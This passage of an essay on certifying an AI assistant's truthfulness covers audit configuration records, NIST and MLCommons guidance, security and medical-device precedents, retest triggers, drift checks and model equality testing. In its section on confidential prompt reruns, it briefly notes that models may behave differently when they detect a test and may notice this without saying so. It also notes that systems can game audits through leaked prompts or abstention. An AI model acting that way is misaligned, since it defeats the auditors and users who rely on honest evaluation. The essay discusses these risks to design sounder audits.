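| Decoding | Temperature 0.7; top-p 1; limit of 1,000 tokens; no fixed seed |
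| Reasoning effort | Medium; low effort also tested on the same prompts, 3.4% false (2.3% to 4.5%) |
| System prompt | Version 14, checksum on file; no other wording tested |
| Search and tools | Live search by a named provider, medical sites only, failed on 0.5% of requests; dose calculator 2.1 |
| Other settings | Memory off; operator's output filter version 3 on; no routing |
| Grading | Grader snapshot and instructions on file; pharmacists checked every answer graded false and 500 graded true |
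| Audit | 1 to 12 September 2026; the pharmacy chain paid the auditor |
| Expiry | 12 March 2027, or earlier if a retest trigger occurs |

Clustering by prompt alone would give an interval of 2.2% to 3.8%. The wider interval is appropriate because the certificate covers later months, when search may work better or worse than during the audit. The entry about payment follows ISED's advice that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer or operator.

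The result doesn't apply to the pharmacy's website, to users with memory switched on, or to another company's assistant with the same model. UMass Chan Medical School has an assessment scheme with a similar limit. The findings apply only to the tested version and configuration, not to the company, the model family or the rest of the product range. The school also declines to call the assessment a certification or an assurance of future performance, which is prudent because the scheme uses only 25 scenarios, chosen by hand.

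### What existing documents require

Current guidance asks evaluators to record the configuration but gives little help on how long a result remains valid.

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It seems not to have published a final version. An early December list of news from NIST's AI centre doesn't include one, and the international network's guide, which the UK institute announced as complete in July, still builds on the draft (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

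The voluntary practices in the NIST AI 800-2 draft include documenting evaluation settings, tracking results, reporting uncertainty and qualifying claims. According to the draft, prompt format and conditions in the test environment can shift results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture. Princeton University researchers who had tested 14 models objected in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeats to be a basic requirement, because one model can fail on a fixed set of tasks while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably. A certificate with a field for ρ would show that difference.

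The draft's advice on internet access needs adapting. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's centre considers internet access a particularly consequential choice, because a model may look up the answers to the test. That is a reason to switch search off when measuring what a model knows. But if users have search, the auditor has to leave it on and prevent cheating by writing new prompts and keeping them private.

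The draft wasn't written for certificates. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no guidance on how often to repeat it or which changes should prompt a new one. The Box Commons is a small organisation that promotes credentials for AI agents, so it has a stake in the subject, but the gap matters for any certificate that remains valid after the day of the audit.

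MLCommons has a much stricter rule for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the tested system as a "complete, fixed instantiation" of a chatbot, including any filters, retrieval, temperature and system prompt. Any change that affects the path from prompt to response makes it a different system. The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, and developers receive their grades but not which prompts their systems failed, which makes it harder to train for the test. Each score applies to a particular release of the benchmark, but the version 1.1 rules set no expiry date.

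AILuminate counts hazardous responses, not false ones, and doesn't test whether answers are useful. MLCommons accepts that a system could do well by producing nothing useful, though it expects such systems to be rare. That may be reasonable for safety, but in a truthfulness audit a system can easily lower its rate of false answers by abstaining, so the certificate's abstention field is essential.

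Commercial assurance related to these documents is growing. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme, backed by companies including KPMG, Google and Microsoft, that offers official testing and a risk label for people without technical training. In October, BSI, the British standards body, launched assurance schemes that cover language model performance (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A label is easier to read than a table of 16 fields, but a buyer can't check a label against a system's settings. The label should therefore link to the full certificate.

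### Precedents from computer security and medical devices

Computer security has used narrow certificates for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, the developer writes a "security target" that defines the product and its security claims. A laboratory then tests a specific version in an "evaluated configuration". Manuals explain how to set the product up that way, and the certificate covers only that version and configuration.

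A certificate can be irrelevant to most users if it covers a configuration they don't use. In 1995, Windows NT 3.5 earned a security rating under an older US scheme for a configuration without networking. The rating was accurate, but many customers had bought the product to run networks.

The Common Criteria also has a procedure for changes to a certified product. The developer submits an analysis of how each change affects security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results.

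Analyzing the impact of a change without testing it works less well for language models than for conventional software, where an engineer can often show that a new help menu doesn't touch the code that checks passwords. Reading a new sentence in a system prompt isn't enough to show that it won't affect answers about drug doses, so even a small edit needs a test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices before they happen. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and it issued guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

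1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

This approach suits a truthfulness certificate better because it allows for changes to the product. It fits less well when the operator doesn't control the model. Unlike a device manufacturer that retrains its own software, a pharmacy can't describe in advance what its provider will change in the next snapshot. The pharmacy can still agree in advance on the test that any new snapshot must pass.

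### Narrow certificates, broad certificates and retest triggers

A certificate can specify a configuration too narrowly or too broadly. If the pharmacy edits its system prompt every week and an audit takes 12 days, a certificate for the exact text will be out of date before the auditor issues it. A certificate for the pharmacy's assistant under any settings would remain valid after every edit but prove very little, because one line in the system prompt can change the rate so much that no single figure could describe the assistant after every possible edit.

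Tested ranges and retest triggers solve part of this problem. Ranges let the operator make certain changes freely, and triggers require a retest after others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what evaluators can infer from test results, lists changes that should reopen a claim, including a model update, a new retrieval index, a revised prompt, a new type of request and a shift in observed failures. The task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules can often stay the same, which makes a retest cheaper than the original audit.

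For the pharmacy, the agreed responses might be:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Switch between low and medium reasoning effort | None, because the auditor tested both |
| New layout in the app, with identical requests to the model | Record it |
| Reworded system prompt, new filter version, known change of serving software | Short retest before release |
| New snapshot or search provider, memory switched on, new instruction about abstaining | New audit |
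| New language, user group or subject | New prompts from that population |
| Alarm from the regular checks | Short retest; suspend the certificate if it fails |

A short retest can compare the new configuration with either the old one or the limit, and comparing it with the limit often takes far fewer prompts. Suppose the true rate is still 3%, and the system passes if its one-sided 95% upper bound is below 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, the standard error can be at most (5 − 3)/(1.645 + 0.842), or 0.80 points, which takes about 450 prompts with one answer each. The auditor would need about 2,470 prompts, each given to both configurations, to show that the rate hasn't risen by a full point if 4% of verdicts differ between them.

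The advantage disappears as a system gets closer to the limit. A system with a true rate of 4% needs about 2,400 prompts to have the same chance of passing. Operators whose systems pass comfortably therefore need fewer prompts to retest them after a change, which gives them a reason to aim well below the limit.

The retest has to be a single planned test, because every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The certifier should count all attempts and require new prompts after a failure.

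Ranges also cover only what the auditor tested. A system that passes at low effort and passes with a reworded prompt may still fail when the two are combined, because settings can interact. Some products change too quickly for this scheme. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* concedes that rapid turnover of models can make a proposed use impractical, but rejects applying old evidence to a new model by default. Operators of such products can still publish results with their test dates, but shouldn't call them a certificate for the current system.

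### When the provider changes something without knowing it

Retest triggers work only if somebody notices the change. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults that had reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. Anthropic hadn't released a new version of the affected models, so a certificate that recorded only the model snapshot would have seemed valid throughout.

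One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Code that should have picked the most likely tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones, depending on the batch size and other details.

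Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. The postmortem shows that routing, serving software and batch size can change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same, and that even the provider may take weeks to find out why. It doesn't give a falsehood rate, so it can't show how much an audit's result would have changed.

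The faults also affected some interfaces more than others. The misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. An auditor who tested there would have learned little about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting, which is a good reason for a certificate to specify the interface.

### Rerunning a confidential set of prompts

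The simplest regular check is to rerun a confidential set of prompts, say once a month, and compare each verdict with the one from the audit. Suppose the falsehood rate rises from 3% to 6% and 5% of verdicts change. The variance of the paired differences is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0491/0.03², or about 430 prompts.

If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year could be as high as 46%. A 1% threshold reduces that to at most 11% but requires about 640 prompts. An alarm should therefore lead to a retest with new prompts before anyone suspends the certificate. Running the prompt set twice during the audit also helps, because it shows the auditor how many verdicts change under the same configuration.

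Even a good monthly check would miss some faults. When the misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, only three or four of 430 prompts would have been misrouted. Even if all of those answers had been false, the measured rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. If the check had fallen in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, about 69 prompts would have been misrouted. Spreading the prompts over the month makes some of them more likely to coincide with a short fault, though few will. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a check made of a few long conversations could easily have missed the fault or greatly exaggerated it.

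The international network recommends a cruder check for degraded serving, which is to run a small set of questions and see whether the scores roughly match published ones. Besides provider-side changes, it names compressed number formats, software bugs and wrongly formatted chat templates as possible causes. The check is a sensible precaution before an audit, but so few questions will reveal only severe faults.

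The provider receives the prompts at each check, so they don't stay secret without precautions. MLCommons asks developers not to record or share its prompts, since they could end up in training data by accident. ISED notes that developers can also generate new training examples from a test set they have seen, and concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the set. An auditor can replace a quarter of the prompts at each check and compare the system's results on the old and new ones. If the system does better on the old prompts, they have probably leaked.

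The checks should look like ordinary use and go through ordinary accounts. The network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may notice this without mentioning it. An operator who recognises the auditor's account could also send the auditor's requests to a better configuration.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

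A more sensitive check asks whether the answers still come from the same distribution, regardless of whether they are true. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from two endpoints, the addresses at which a provider serves a model. With k as a measure of how similar two answers are, the test statistic is

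average k within endpoint A + average k within endpoint B − 2 × average k between A and B.

For example, k could be the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. If k averages 0.60 within A, 0.58 within B and 0.50 between them, the statistic is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It should be close to zero if both endpoints serve the same model with the same settings. To see how large it could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

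Gao and colleagues' test used an average of ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4% to detect the alterations they tried, such as compressing or fine-tuning a model. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven served a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. The providers and models have since changed, so that share may be quite different now.

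Later methods are cheaper or harder to evade. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and tracks its probability over time. It detected one step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) reports that tests based only on text are unreliable when a provider makes subtle changes or substitutes another model for only some requests.

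For a certificate, the auditor can save several answers to a few dozen short prompts during the audit and use them as the reference sample. This works for closed models too, because it doesn't require the weights. If the product uses live search, the auditor should run this test with search off, because changes in web content would otherwise look like changes in the model.

A detected difference isn't evidence of more falsehoods, because a new type of chip might change "Queens, New York" to "New York City" often enough for the test to detect without changing any verdict. A clean result doesn't rule out more falsehoods either, because the search engine may have become worse while the model stayed the same. The test therefore works best as a cheap weekly check that can trigger a retest, alongside the monthly rerun of graded prompts.

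None of these methods lets a user confirm that the system answering a question is the certified one. Cryptographic signatures could help by tying a result to a particular model and test. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined evaluation services from Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none signed its results. It classes signed evaluation results as a research subject, not a product operators can already buy. A March 2026 NIST report covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. For now, a certifier needs a contract that gives it access to the operator's request logs and change records, and the right to run unannounced tests.
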